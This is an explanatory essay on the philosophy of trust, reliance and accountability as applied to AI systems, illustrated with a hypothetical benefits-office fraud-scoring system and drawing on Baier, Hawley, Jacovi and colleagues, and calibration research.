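# Warranted trust in AI systems: reliability, accountability and slogans of trust

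## What do trust, reliance and accountability mean?

Trust is a form of reliance. To trust someone is to depend on them for something while knowing that they could fail. On most philosophical accounts, it is also to expect something more of them, such as goodwill or a commitment. Governments, hospitals and banks now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to sort applications, score risks and recommend decisions, so officials and companies speak of "trustworthy AI". Much of the careful work on the meaning of trust comes from moral philosophers who had only people in mind, but their distinctions are still the best way to find out what someone means when they ask for trust.

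A hypothetical benefits office that pays housing support has bought a system from a private vendor. The system scores every claim and flags the highest-scoring ones as possibly fraudulent. Payments on a flagged claim stop until a caseworker has reviewed it.

In the first week, everyone is told to "trust the system". The office's director says it to a caseworker, meaning she should act on a flag without working through the file from scratch. A press officer says it to a claimant whose rent money has stopped, meaning he should accept that the stop was fair, although he cannot see how the score was produced and has no other office to turn to. The vendor's sales team says it to the agency, which has to stake its budget and its legal position on the vendor's own accuracy figures. The agency's lawyers say it to the vendor because they want a guarantee that the system will work on claims the vendor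 has never seen, entered by staff it did not train.

### Trusting someone with something

People usually trust others only in certain matters. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, Durán and Pozzi (2025) give the example of a patient who might trust a doctor to prescribe medicine but not to repair a car. Philosophers therefore tend to describe trust as a three-place relation, in which A trusts B to do C. The political theorist Russell Hardin used this form in 2002, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry. In *Trust and Antitrust*, the 1986 essay that much of the present debate builds on, the moral philosopher Annette Baier wrote instead that A trusts B "with valued thing C".

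In Baier's version, B has limited discretion in looking after C. She writes that a babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, however great his good will. Similarly, a claimant who sends in his bank statements entrusts them to the office so that it can check his claim. An official who passed them to another department for an unrelated purpose would have gone beyond what the claimant entrusted to her, even if no harm came of it.

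"Trust the system" leaves most of this unspecified. For the caseworker, B may be the software and C a sensible ranking of claims, though philosophers dispute whether software can be B at all. For the claimant, B is more plausibly the office, and C is his rent. Evidence that helps answer the caseworker's question, such as a good test result, may do little to answer the claimant's.

Trust also involves risk. If the office could guarantee that it would never stop an honest claim, the claimant would not need to trust it. Baier's first approximation to a definition of trust is "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", and she adds that one might also fear the other's indifference. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reports that psychologists most often define trust in a similar way, as a willingness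 to be vulnerable to what another party does.

Checking lowers the risk, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that, beyond a certain threshold, the more one monitors and constrains another person, the less one trusts them. A caseworker who rebuilds every flagged file from the original documents still uses the system, but she now relies on her own checks instead of trusting it.

The word "accepted" in Baier's definition fits the agency, which chose to buy the system, better than the claimant, who made no such choice. The philosopher Karen Jones offers a useful term for his position in her manuscript *From Trust to Trustworthiness*. She writes that to count on something is to build into one's plans an expectation that will leave one worse off if it turns out false. People often create such a dependency by making a plan when they could have planned otherwise. But Jones also allows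 for inescapable dependencies, in which a person has to count on an outcome that they gravely doubt.

### Betrayal and disappointment

Baier writes that "we can still rely where we no longer trust." Her example is a local shop where someone has deliberately poisoned food on the shelves. The customers may have no choice but to keep buying there. Even if they have lost all trust in the people around them, they can rely on other shoppers' fear of the new security guards, or on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits.

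Baier distinguishes trust from reliance by the reaction that fits when things go wrong. Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down, because he had never taken on the job of telling them the time. Trust, by contrast, "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Baier's explanation is that a person who trusts depends on the other's good will towards her, whereas Kant's neighbours depended on his habits. Similarly, a comedian depends on an audience's reactions and a blackmailer on his victim's fear, but neither is trusting anyone.

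Later writers have often shortened Baier's sentence to the claim that breaches of trust are betrayals. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* objects that this drops her middle term, being let down, which most of the literature ignores. The omission matters for ordinary dealings with officials. A claimant whose caseworker forgot to read his letter has grounds for complaint that Kant's neighbours lacked, but "betrayal" would be a strong word for it. At the other extreme, parents sometimes lend a teenager the car while half expecting him to misuse it, hoping the gesture will make him more responsible. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust, and if it fails, the parents are arguably only disappointed.

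Not everyone distinguishes trust from reliance. On what Jones calls risk-assessment views, trusting someone just means judging that the risk of relying on them is low, and their reasons for acting are irrelevant. These views are simple and suit much of social science. But they imply that a blackmailer who is confident his victim will pay trusts the victim, which most philosophers take as a reason to look for a fuller account of trust.

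### What trust adds to reliance

Baier's answer was good will, and Jones's early work developed it. Jones's 1996 formula, quoted in Viehoff's *Making Trust Safe for AI?* (2023), puts "an attitude of optimism about the other person's goodwill" at the centre of trust. Trust also includes optimism about the person's competence, since a kind person who cannot do the job is a poor choice to trust with it. Jones added the expectation that the trusted person will be motivated directly by the thought that someone is counting on her. She needed this because people can feel good will towards us and still object to our counting on them.

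The goodwill account of trust faces two objections. Goodwill looks unnecessary, because we seem to trust strangers without supposing that they feel anything for us. Reliance on goodwill also seems insufficient, because a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her. One can broaden "goodwill" to include conscientiousness and the like, but Jones herself came to think that this made it a catchall for any positive motive. In *From Trust to Trustworthiness* she drops it and defines trustworthiness as competence together with direct responsiveness to the fact that the other person is counting on you.

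Hardin explained trust in terms of self-interest. On his account, which he called encapsulated interest, I trust you when I can reasonably expect you to treat my interests as part of your own because you want our relationship to continue. This describes the relationship between agency and vendor quite well. The vendor hopes to renew its licence, so it has its own reason to care whether the agency is satisfied. It has no comparable reason to care about the claimant, who did not choose the product and cannot switch to another.

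Hardin's critics usually object that his definition describes reliability, not trustworthiness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He counts as trustworthy on Hardin's definition because his interest in maintaining the relationship leads him to serve most of their interests, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew his motive.

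Katherine Hawley left motives out of her account of trust. On her account, to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet that commitment, whatever their reason for meeting it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of a person who reliably brings too much lunch to work. A colleague might come to rely on the leftovers, but the person never committed to providing them, so the colleague would have no grounds for feeling betrayed if there were none one day. Commitments in Hawley's sense need not be promises. They can be implicit or unwelcome, and they can come with a role, as a caseworker's post commits her to reading the file.

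Her account also explains distrust, which the others handle badly. To distrust someone, for Hawley, is to believe that they have a commitment and to decline to rely on them to keep it. That leaves room for a third condition in which neither attitude is in place. Hawley (2020), in *How To Be Trustworthy*, a post introducing her book of that name, stresses that people can misunderstand what someone has committed to and then unfairly call her untrustworthy for not doing it. Suppose the vendor undertook only to rank claims for human review, and the agency came to treat a flag as a finding of fraud. The agency's trust would be misplaced, though the vendor had broken no commitment. (It might deserve blame on other grounds, for instance if its salespeople had encouraged the mistake.)

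Hawley's account has counterexamples too. Andrew Kirton describes an enlisted man whose ship had sunk and who trusted the navy rescuers to ignore their standing commitment to save officers first, since the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats while the men were struggling in the water. The rescuers kept to their duty, and he felt betrayed. A claimant with an eviction notice may hope that a caseworker will bend a rule for him. Still, Hawley's account seems the most useful of the three for dealings between citizens and a public office, because an official owes a claimant a proper decision whether or not she feels any warmth towards him or the office gains by it.

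### Trust and trustworthiness

All these writers distinguish trust, which is A's attitude towards B, from trustworthiness, which is the property of B that makes A's trust deserved. B can be trustworthy even if nobody trusts B.

Trust and trustworthiness can occur without each other. Durán and Pozzi cite Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without medical qualifications before a court found her guilty of fraud. Her patients very likely trusted her, but they were wrong to think she was qualified, though many may have had no reason to doubt it. Conversely, a listener biased against a speaker's gender, race or class may refuse to believe someone who is honest and well informed.

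The Alemi case also shows why "warranted" trust can mean two things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls trust justified when it is rational, for example because it rests on good evidence, and well-grounded when the trusted person is trustworthy. A patient who saw Alemi working in a respectable clinic might have had justified trust that was not well-grounded. AI researchers have since proposed a stricter, causal definition, under which trust is warranted only if the system's actual ability causes it.

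A survey showing that most claimants trust the benefits office's fraud system would be evidence of claimants' attitudes, not of the system's trustworthiness. Everett and colleagues separate actual from perceived trustworthiness for this reason, and note that engineers may be able to build a safe and reliable system but cannot program people's trust in it. They also separate the attitude of trust from behaviour. For example, a caseworker with forty files to close by Friday may accept every flag while thinking the system is poor.

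In her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, the British philosopher Onora O'Neill drew the practical conclusion that people need to place their trust well, trusting the trustworthy and refusing to trust the rest. To do this, they need information they can check and judge for themselves. Politicians and managers who worry about a "crisis of trust" tend to want more trust, which she thought was the wrong aim. More trust in Alemi, for example, would have made matters worse. By O'Neill's standard, a claimant who refuses to trust a bad fraud system has done as well as one who trusts a good one.

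### Reliability, accountability, deference and institutional trust

Reliability is how often a system does what it is meant to do under the conditions in which people use it. The benefits office can measure it by counting, among its own claims, the honest ones the system flags and the fraudulent ones it passes. A figure from the vendor's test data may not apply to those claims.

Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or organisation to explain a decision, answer for it, and face sanction or make repair if it was wrong. If the office stops a payment, explaining the decision means giving the claimant the reasons in his case. Answering for it means that a particular official has to defend those reasons if the claimant challenges them. A sanction might be a fine or a reprimand. Repair would include making the back payment, correcting the record, and perhaps reimbursing the late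 fees his landlord charged.

Accountability is closely tied to the idea that trust is more than prediction. The philosopher Margaret Urban Walker argues that when we trust people, we hold them responsible. We expect them to act as they should, which is different from predicting what they will do. Accounts of trust differ on whether the threat of sanctions supports trust or replaces it. Baier holds that relying only on someone's fear is not trusting them, while Walker counts "fear of penalties for poor performance" among the motives a trustworthy person may have.

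Deference is accepting a system's output in place of one's own judgement. A caseworker defers when she thinks a claim looks honest but stops the payment because the system flagged it. If she had concluded on her own that the claim was suspect, she would only be agreeing with the system's output.

Institutional trust is trust in the rules, officials and sanctions that govern an activity, rather than in one person or machine. A claimant might know nothing about the software and still trust that an appeal tribunal will hear him and that the office will obey its ruling. Philosophers disagree about how far accounts of trust between people apply to institutions. Durán and Pozzi think that extending them from individuals to institutions should not be too hard. Hawley was sceptical because she thought the distinction between trust and reliance does not apply to groups. Bennett (2023), in *Trusting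 groups*, argues against her that it can. If Hawley was right, the claimant can rely on the tribunal and be disappointed in it, but it would not be strictly accurate for him to say that it betrayed him.

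## What makes trust in an AI system warranted?

A patient can have good reasons to trust a fraudulent psychiatrist, and a caseworker can trust an excellent fraud-detection system for bad reasons. To distinguish such cases in AI, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that trust is warranted only when the system's actual ability causes it. They were writing for researchers in explainable AI, who build tools to show how a system reached its output. Those researchers often gave trust as their goal without defining it or saying when more of it would be good.

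### Risk and the contract

Trust involves risk on this account too, but the person has to be aware of the risk. She has to see that using the system might or might not turn out badly for her. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a loan officer who uses an AI credit score and risks approving an applicant who later defaults. By contrast, a caseworker who thinks a wrong flag will have no bad consequences for her may routinely accept flags without trusting the system in this sense.

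Much research on trust does not meet this condition. Experimenters often ask people whether they trust a system on a task they could easily do themselves and where a mistake would harm nobody. Jacovi and colleagues roughly sorted the seven datasets in ERASER, a benchmark for explainable language systems, by how much reading each task required and how serious an error would be. Only two or three involved enough reading and serious enough errors for a question about trust to make sense.

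The account must also specify what the person trusts the system to do. Jacovi and colleagues call this a contract, building on Hawley's idea that trust concerns commitments. A contract can be a legal document or an unwritten expectation, and it applies in a particular context. For example, a medical classifier may keep a contract of accuracy for patients like those in its training data but break it for others. Jacovi and colleagues say that a person trusts a system to keep a contract if the person believes the system can keep it and accepts vulnerability to what the system does. The system is trustworthy with respect to that contract if it can actually keep it.

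Even "the system is accurate" can stand for different contracts. In a version of an example from Jacovi and colleagues, two systems each judge half of all loan applications correctly, no better than a coin toss. One makes its mistakes at random, so it is useless to a loan officer. The other is usually right about salaried applicants and usually wrong about the self-employed. An explanation tool has revealed this pattern, so the officer can use that system for salaried applicants. The researchers conclude that trusting a system to be correct means trusting that one can tell its good outputs from its bad ones.

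The benefits office's system might have several contracts. The agency might expect it to rank fraudulent claims above honest ones, treat claimants alike whatever their nationality, and keep claimants' bank details private. Evidence that it keeps one of these contracts is not evidence that it keeps the others. Jacovi and colleagues suggest the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI as a source of useful contracts, and they insist that anyone discussing trust in an AI system should state the contract explicitly. They chose the word "contract" because it implies that the developer has an obligation.

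### Trust caused by ability

A person's trust in an AI model is warranted if it is caused by the model's ability to keep a contract, meaning the behavior the person trusts it to maintain. Jacovi and colleagues explain "caused" in terms of intervention, so it must be possible, at least in theory, to change the person's trust by changing the model's ability.

A user might trust a system's predictions because the system has a polished interface. Polished interfaces and good predictions tend to go together, since a developer with a large budget can pay for both, but the interface does not make the predictions good. If the developer kept the interface but ruined the predictions without telling users, she would still trust the system, so her trust is unwarranted. Another user might trust the same system because he has seen many of its predictions come true. His trust is warranted because it would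 fall if the predictions got worse.

Jacovi and colleagues cite a real case similar to the interface example, a study of a clinical tool whose interface could raise doctors' confidence without significantly raising their accuracy. The wording of a chatbot's answer can have a similar effect. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports research in which people found fluent, well-structured answers more trustworthy whether or not they were true. *Between Knowledge and Care* (2026), a study of AI advice for people with diabetes, calls this the "fluency illusion" and suggests it is stronger in users who lack the expertise to spot errors.

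Trust based on a system's reputation seems to be warranted in some cases. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023), a survey of 96 studies, counts reputation as a source of unwarranted trust because it does not make a system any more reliable. But if a reputation rests on published test results, it would suffer when the system got worse, and so would any trust based on it. This would not happen with a reputation that the vendor bought with advertising.

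Unwarranted trust need not end badly. If the system with the polished interface is also good, it will fulfil its contract and its user will never feel betrayed. Jacovi and colleagues accept this and still call the trust unwarranted. An agency that picked its vendor for the sales presentation may have bought a good product, but an equally good presentation would have persuaded it to buy a bad one, and it may not notice if the vendor's next update ruins the scores.

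### Intrinsic and extrinsic trust

Nobody can observe an ability directly, so people have to infer it from other evidence. Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two sources of warranted trust, intrinsic and extrinsic.

A person gains intrinsic trust in an AI system when she understands how it actually reaches its outputs and that process matches what she has grounds to expect of good reasoning on the task. A patient can come to trust a doctor in a similar way when the doctor cites respectable studies that support her advice, even if the patient doesn't understand the studies.

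Intrinsic trust requires more than a simple system. Anyone can follow a small decision tree, which is a series of questions leading to an answer, but a person who knows nothing about the subject has no expectations to compare it with. An experienced caseworker has such expectations, so she has reason to take a flag more seriously if she learns that it came from a mismatch between the declared rent and the tenancy agreement, and to ignore the score if she learns that it rose with the number of commas in the claimant's letter. The explanation also has to be true, because a made-up one that pleased her would be no better a reason for trust than a polished interface.

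Extrinsic trust comes from observed behaviour, as when a patient trusts a doctor because of her long record of correct diagnoses. The evidence can come from an expert who has examined the system, from records of its use, or from a test set of cases with known answers. Records of use are the most realistic, though the office may never learn the truth about many claims. Test sets are less realistic, but a tester can design them for a particular contract, for instance to compare error rates for people of different races.

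Jacovi and colleagues describe extrinsic trust as trust in the evaluation. It is warranted only if the test answers are correct, the test cases resemble those the system will handle, and a good score implies that the system can fulfil its contract. If the office's old files apply the label "fraud" to every claim that an official once suspected, a system could score well just by reproducing those suspicions. Such failures are harder to detect when nobody can follow how the system works.

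A claimant whose rent money has stopped cannot inspect the scoring or the office's records, so if he trusts the system, he probably does so on someone else's word. Jacovi and colleagues treat trust in an expert's word, like trust in the developer, as trust between people, and they hold that their definition of warrant does not apply to trust of that kind. Their account therefore fits the caseworker's position much better than the claimant's.

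### Testing whether trust is warranted

A survey of attitudes cannot show whether trust is warranted, so Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring people's trust, changing the system's real ability, and then measuring trust again. The experimenter can weaken the system, improve it, or replace it with one that is always right. The more people's trust changes, the more warranted it was.

Suppose the benefits office measures trust by how often staff accept a flag, and they accept 80% of the 1,000 flags they see each month. At first, 800 of the flags are sound, meaning that a full investigation would confirm them. The office's testers then secretly degrade the scoring so that only 500 of the next month's 1,000 flags are sound, but leave the screens and wording unchanged.

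If acceptance falls only to 78%, the staff's trust depended very little on the system's accuracy. They now accept 780 flags, at least 280 of which are unsound, because only 500 flags are sound in total. With samples of this size, a fall of two points could even be due to chance. Staff may be following the director's instructions or rushing to close files. Or they might have reacted to the errors if they had found out how the flagged claims turned out. In the chatbot experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people relied more on accurate assistants than on inaccurate ones only when they got feedback on their answers.

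If acceptance falls to 45%, accuracy was an important cause of the staff's trust, but they may still be rejecting the wrong flags. The 450 flags they accept might all be sound, or staff might have become equally wary of every flag, in which case about half of those they accept would be unsound. To find out, the testers would have to compare individual decisions with the results of investigations.

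The testers also have to change only the system's ability. If the degraded version ran slowly or displayed odd error messages, staff might be reacting to those. Keeping everything else fixed deals with a difficult case for the definition. A vendor might earn enough from a good system to pay for a better interface, and users might then trust the system because of the interface. The system's ability would be a distant cause of that trust, but the users would not notice if the predictions got worse.

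Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, adds that participants need a task with a measurable result, something to lose, and a real choice about whether to rely on the system. He complains that most studies give people an explanation and a questionnaire, then treat higher trust as success. If the explanation reveals a poor system, trust ought to fall. These conditions are hard for a benefits office to meet. Secretly degrading a live system would harm claimants, but staff would have less to lose in a test on closed files.

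### Calibration

An older standard for good trust is calibration. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, a review of research on how people work with automated machinery, define it as the correspondence between a person's trust in automation and the automation's capabilities. Too much trust leads to misuse. For example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Too little leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers.

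A person's trust in a system can be calibrated without being warranted, although some later work, including *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), treats the two as the same thing. Suppose a caseworker accepts 80% of a system's outputs at random, and the system happens to be right 80% of the time. Her trust is calibrated because her acceptance rate matches the system's accuracy, but it is not warranted because the match is luck. If the system's accuracy fell to 50%, she would still accept 80% of its outputs. Even at 80% accuracy, she would do better by accepting everything. Out of every 100 outputs, she accepts on average 64 that are right and rejects 4 that are wrong, so she makes the correct choice 68 times instead of 80.

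Lee and See define resolution as how precisely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and her trust does not distinguish between them at all. They also define specificity, which is high when trust follows the capability of particular functions, or changes as that capability changes over time. A caseworker whose trust was highly specific might accept flags about rent but not about self-employed income, and check more carefully in the weeks after a software update.

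Trust can also be warranted but badly calibrated. If staff accepted 95% of flags when 80% were sound, and 65% when 50% were sound, they would be responding to the system's ability but trusting it too much in both cases. According to Wischnewski and colleagues, the most common way of measuring calibration would not detect this, because it only tests whether people trust a more reliable system more than a less reliable one. They also found no field studies, so it is unclear how well the results would apply in a real office.

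### Problems with the causal definition

Taken literally, the definition counts too much trust as warranted. If the system started flagging every claim in the country, even the most trusting caseworkers would stop accepting its flags. Changing the system's ability can therefore change their trust, so their trust counts as warranted even if they would have missed any less extreme failure. The same is true of the user impressed by the polished interface.

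The best reply is that warrant comes in degrees. Jacovi and colleagues treat warranted trust in a given contract as all or nothing, but their test measures an amount, and Miller later conceded that trust is better represented as a sliding scale. One could divide the change in acceptance by the change in accuracy. In the benefits office, where the share of sound flags fell by 30 points, a 2-point fall in acceptance gives a ratio of about 0.07, while a 35-point fall gives about 1.17, a slight overreaction. The office would still have to decide which failures it needs staff to notice. If a drop from 80% to 70% already breaks the contract, trust that responds only to absurd failures has very little warrant.

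Another problem is that a user may be unable to give reasons for her trust. Imagine a caseworker who accepts more of the system's flags when they are good and fewer when they are bad, but can say only that some feel wrong. Her trust passes the test. But *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* holds that people should be able to support their trust with relevant and justifiable reasons. In *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care*, an expert panel likewise described warranted trust as justified, plausible and well grounded, which requires more than the right cause.

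One defence of the causal definition is that other people can check whether the caseworker's trust follows the system's ability. Test results might show that her hunches are good even though she cannot explain them. People often cannot say exactly why they trust a colleague's judgement, and it would be odd to call all such trust unwarranted. This defence may not satisfy the claimant, because the caseworker owes him a reason if she stops his payment, and a feeling is not enough. But she owes him a reason because of her decision, whether or not her trust in the system is warranted.

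The definition also allows the contract to be unjust. Suppose the agency orders a system that singles out claimants born abroad for extra checks, whatever their files contain. The system does this without error, and staff trust it to do so because they have watched it work. Under the definition, their trust is warranted and the system is trustworthy with respect to that contract, which sounds perverse.

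The best reply is that the verdict covers only that one contract. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) treats a system's trustworthiness as a profile of many contracts, and this system would fail a contract of equal treatment. Separating the contracts also helps locate the fault, which lies with the officials who ordered the system and not with the staff's assessment of the software. But this only helps if someone includes equal treatment in the profile, and claimants rarely have a say in that. So when an official calls a system trustworthy, it makes sense to ask which contract she means and who chose it.

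### Warranted distrust and misplaced trust

Like Hawley, Jacovi and colleagues treat distrust as more than a lack of trust. They consider distrust warranted if it results from the system's inability to keep the contract. They think developers should welcome warranted distrust, because it lets people use an imperfect system for what it does well. They quote Robert Hoffman, who trusts his word processor with simple documents and is equally confident that it will crash on long ones.

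Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, suggest that trust and distrust are separate dimensions, so a person can have a healthy amount of both. Increasing people's trust may help if they are neglecting a good system. But to avoid relying on a system when it is wrong, they need to be able to identify reasons not to rely on it, which is different from just being less willing to rely on it. Peters and Visser base this mainly on research about trust between people, and it is still a proposal for AI.

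People may also withhold trust before they have seen a system fail. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that users are right to withhold deference when a system has not demonstrated its reliability, for instance because its training data are opaque. Suppose a caseworker refuses to defer to a good system because the vendor has published no results. She is suspending her trust until she has evidence, which seems the right response to an untested product. This is not quite warranted distrust in the causal sense, because no weakness in the system caused her doubts.

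*Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* sets out how trust and distrust can go wrong. It starts from the idea that a true belief is not knowledge if the person who holds it has no justification for it. Similarly, a patient can trust a good system, or distrust a bad one, for the wrong reason. The article distinguishes eight cases and illustrates them with hypothetical examples.

| The patient's attitude | Better ground | Worse ground |
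|---|---|---|
| Trusts a trustworthy system | Its past performance and validation | It is convenient to use |
| Trusts an untrustworthy system | One recommendation agrees with accepted medical judgement | Aggressive marketing |
| Distrusts a trustworthy system | One piece of dangerous, outlying advice | Antisemitic beliefs about the company's head |
| Distrusts an untrustworthy system | Its developers trained it only on other populations | An unfounded belief that the company's head belongs to a secret cabal |

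Trust or distrust is well placed in only two of the eight cases, trusting the trustworthy system because of its performance and distrusting the untrustworthy one because of its training data. The patient who trusts a good system because it is convenient will probably get good advice, but the same habit could lead her to trust a dangerous one.

Judging a system by a single recommendation is probably the easiest mistake for a careful person to make. The article mentions Watson for Oncology, a system that suggested overly aggressive cancer treatments. A patient who happened to receive a sensible recommendation from such a system might wrongly conclude that it was safe in general. Similarly, a caseworker who gives up on a good fraud system after one embarrassing flag has drawn too much from a relevant fact.

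Most patients cannot assess a medical AI system's performance themselves, so according to the article, they may rely on a medicines regulator's approval. Under the causal definition, trust based on that approval is warranted only if the regulator would have rejected a worse system.

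## Can an AI system be trusted, or only relied on?

The causal definition of warranted trust assumes that people can trust an AI system, which many philosophers deny. On their view, a caseworker can have excellent reasons to rely on a fraud-detection system, but she does not trust it, just as Kant's neighbours relied on his regular walks to tell the time but did not trust him to tell them.

The dispute intensified in 2019, when the European Commission's expert group on AI published its guidelines for "trustworthy AI". The group wanted the people and organisations behind AI to be trustworthy, which few people object to, but it also applied the word to the technology itself.

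### The case against trusting machines

The argument against has three premises:

1. To trust someone is to rely on them and also to expect that they will act from goodwill towards you or because they have a commitment to you.
2. Only something that can care about people can have goodwill, and only something that others can hold responsible can have a commitment.
3. Present AI systems cannot care about anyone, and nobody can hold them responsible.

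People can therefore only rely on AI systems, not trust them. Anyone who claims to trust one is either using the word loosely or mistaken about what the system is.

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) defends a detailed version of this argument. Ryan grants that people can have confidence in an AI system, believe it competent and be vulnerable to what it does. A claimant whose rent depends on a fraud score, for example, is vulnerable. His doubts are about betrayal and motive, and he tests AI against three kinds of account of trust.

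On affective accounts, such as Baier's and Jones's early one, the trusted party has to be moved by the fact that someone is counting on it. Ryan argues that engineers can program a system to imitate an emotional reaction, but that its decisions still do not matter to it. On normative accounts, the trusted party has to understand what others expect of it, be a fit target for blame if it fails, and be free to refuse. In Ryan's example, a friend confides that he has a kidnapped politician in his basement, and a person can see that this is a good reason to break the friend's trust and call the police.

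On rational accounts, trusting someone just means predicting that they will do what you want. AI can be trusted in this sense, but Ryan says that this is only reliance. Drawing on O'Neill, he argues that competent people with the same evidence should agree about how reliable someone is but may still disagree about whether to trust that person. People also sign peace treaties with those who have broken agreements before, so they sometimes trust others despite their record.

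These examples show that trust between people can differ from prediction, but not that prediction is never enough for trust. A social scientist who holds a risk-assessment view could therefore agree with everything Ryan says about machines and still say that people trust them. Most of the disagreement is about the first premise, and no discovery about AI would settle it.

The test of betrayal is also less clear than Ryan suggests. He discusses a story by Herman Tavani in which a future car's robot chauffeur will not drive through a red light, even though Tavani needs to get his wife to hospital. Tavani feels let down but admits that accusing the robot of betrayal would be unfair, because its program left it no choice. Ryan concludes that Tavani was merely disappointed. But Baier placed feeling let down between disappointment and betrayal, and the story does not show that Tavani was mistaken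 to feel it.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the European expert group, objected more bluntly. *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (Freiman, 2022) quotes him as calling the idea "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He made a separate criticism when he called the phrase a marketing story. If he is right that only humans can be either, a fraud-detection system that works badly is not untrustworthy, because the word doesn't apply to software. His practical worry was that robust AI would make an unethical government better at behaving unethically. For example, software that never crashed would help an office that wanted to drive honest claimants away.

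The claim that only humans can be trusted goes further than the three premises do. Freiman cites Braun, Bleher and Hummel, who point out that people speak of trusting guide dogs, prostheses and institutions. Guide dogs are a particularly hard case for the argument. A guide dog may well be attached to its owner, which is at least close to goodwill, but nobody would hold it morally responsible for leading its owner into danger.

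In *AI & Global Governance*, a 2018 post for the United Nations University, Joanna Bryson defines trust as a relationship between peers in which one believes the other's promises without being certain what the other will do. AI is a set of techniques for developing software, so it is not anyone's peer. This definition seems too narrow, since small children trust their parents, who are not their peers.

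Bryson's more important argument is that nobody should need to trust AI. Engineers can find out how likely a system is to do its task, and the law can hold the people behind it to account for any damage. She rejects the objection that machine learning is too complex for this, because the people who run banks and governments also learn and act autonomously, and their brains are far harder to inspect than software. Yet societies have held these institutions to account for centuries by keeping records of who did what and why. After each fatal crash of a driverless car, she writes, the world knew within a week what the car had perceived and why it acted as it did.

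But under Bryson's proposal, a claimant would still have to take the engineers' word for the test results. He would be trusting people, which is where she thinks trust belongs.

Joshua Hatherley, as Durán and Pozzi summarise him, separates trust from prediction in medicine much as Walker does. A patient can judge that her doctor ought to act in her interest, but a diagnostic program cannot have such an obligation. Hatherley would therefore speak of "reliable AI" and keep the word "trust" for relations between beings with agency. Durán and Pozzi also cite DeCamp and Tilburt, who fear that talk of trusting AI will make patients trust doctors less. A doctor who is less accurate than a program on some task might look less trustworthy, even though patients also trust her for her motives and care. Confirming this prediction would require a study of patients.

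### Obligations that come from a function

People do say that machines ought to do things, for example that a kettle ought to switch itself off when the water boils. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Simion and Kelp, 2023) bases its account on obligations of this kind, which come from a thing's function.

On Simion and Kelp's account, an AI system is trustworthy with respect to a task, roughly, if the task is its function and it is strongly enough disposed to carry it out, so it doesn't need feelings. A thing can get a function from its designer, or from its history, when it still exists because of what it did in the past. Hearts, for example, have the function of pumping blood because animals whose hearts pumped blood survived. The account also suggests why policymakers ask for safety, justice and explainability, since a system without them will often fail to fulfil its function.

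Critics have replied that a system's function can work against the interests of the person who has to trust it. Suppose the agency asked the vendor for a system that would save money by stopping as many payments as the courts would tolerate. A system that did this dependably would fulfil its function, but no claimant should trust it. One proposed solution is to derive the system's obligations from its role in a social practice. A system that takes over part of a caseworker's job would then have to meet the standards for that job, whatever its buyer wanted, and it could do so without being conscious or morally responsible.

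The account may also confuse weakness with untrustworthiness. It works well for a cancer detector, whose function is to report accurately what a scan shows. But a chess program designed to win fails at its function if it loses most of its games to a stronger program, and "untrustworthy" seems the wrong word for it.

Ryan could object that the word "obligation" has changed meaning. A heart that stops has failed to do what it ought to do, but nobody blames it. Simion and Kelp have found a sense in which machines can have obligations, but failing to meet an obligation of this kind does not make blame appropriate.

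Philip Nickel deals with blame by separating the system from the people responsible for it. As Viehoff reports his account, one party trusts another when it gives the other discretion over something of value because it expects that the other will perform and is required to. Durán and Pozzi give the example of a doctor who lets an AI system estimate which patients will need intensive care after surgery. The doctor expects the system to work as it should, but its designers have the moral obligation to make it work. Nickel says the doctor trusts the designers "through the AI application".

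This fits Baier's idea that trust involves limited discretion. The benefits office gives the system discretion over the claimant's rent if a high fraud score stops the payment before anyone has looked at the file, but not if a caseworker reads the score along with the rest of the file.

Viehoff doubts that Nickel can keep the system as the object of trust. If your phone fails and you feel betrayed by the engineer who designed it, you trusted the engineer rather than the phone. Margit Sutrop accepts this conclusion and says that trust in AI is always trust in the people and institutions responsible for it. Durán and Pozzi object that designers cannot always foresee how a system that keeps learning will behave. This makes it harder to say when the designers have broken someone's trust, but it does not make the software a better candidate for trust. People can still blame a vendor for releasing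 a system whose behaviour it cannot predict.

### Reliance without checking

Andrea Ferrario and colleagues leave goodwill and obligation out of their account of trust. They define "simple trust" as willingness to rely on something without planning to gather or process further information about whether it can do the job. Durán and Pozzi describe how this trust develops in a doctor using a system that recommends treatments. At first, she compares its advice with her own judgement and keeps revising her opinion of it. After enough good results, she stops checking, and at that point she trusts it. If she also believes the system is trustworthy, she has what Ferrario and colleagues call "paradigmatic trust".

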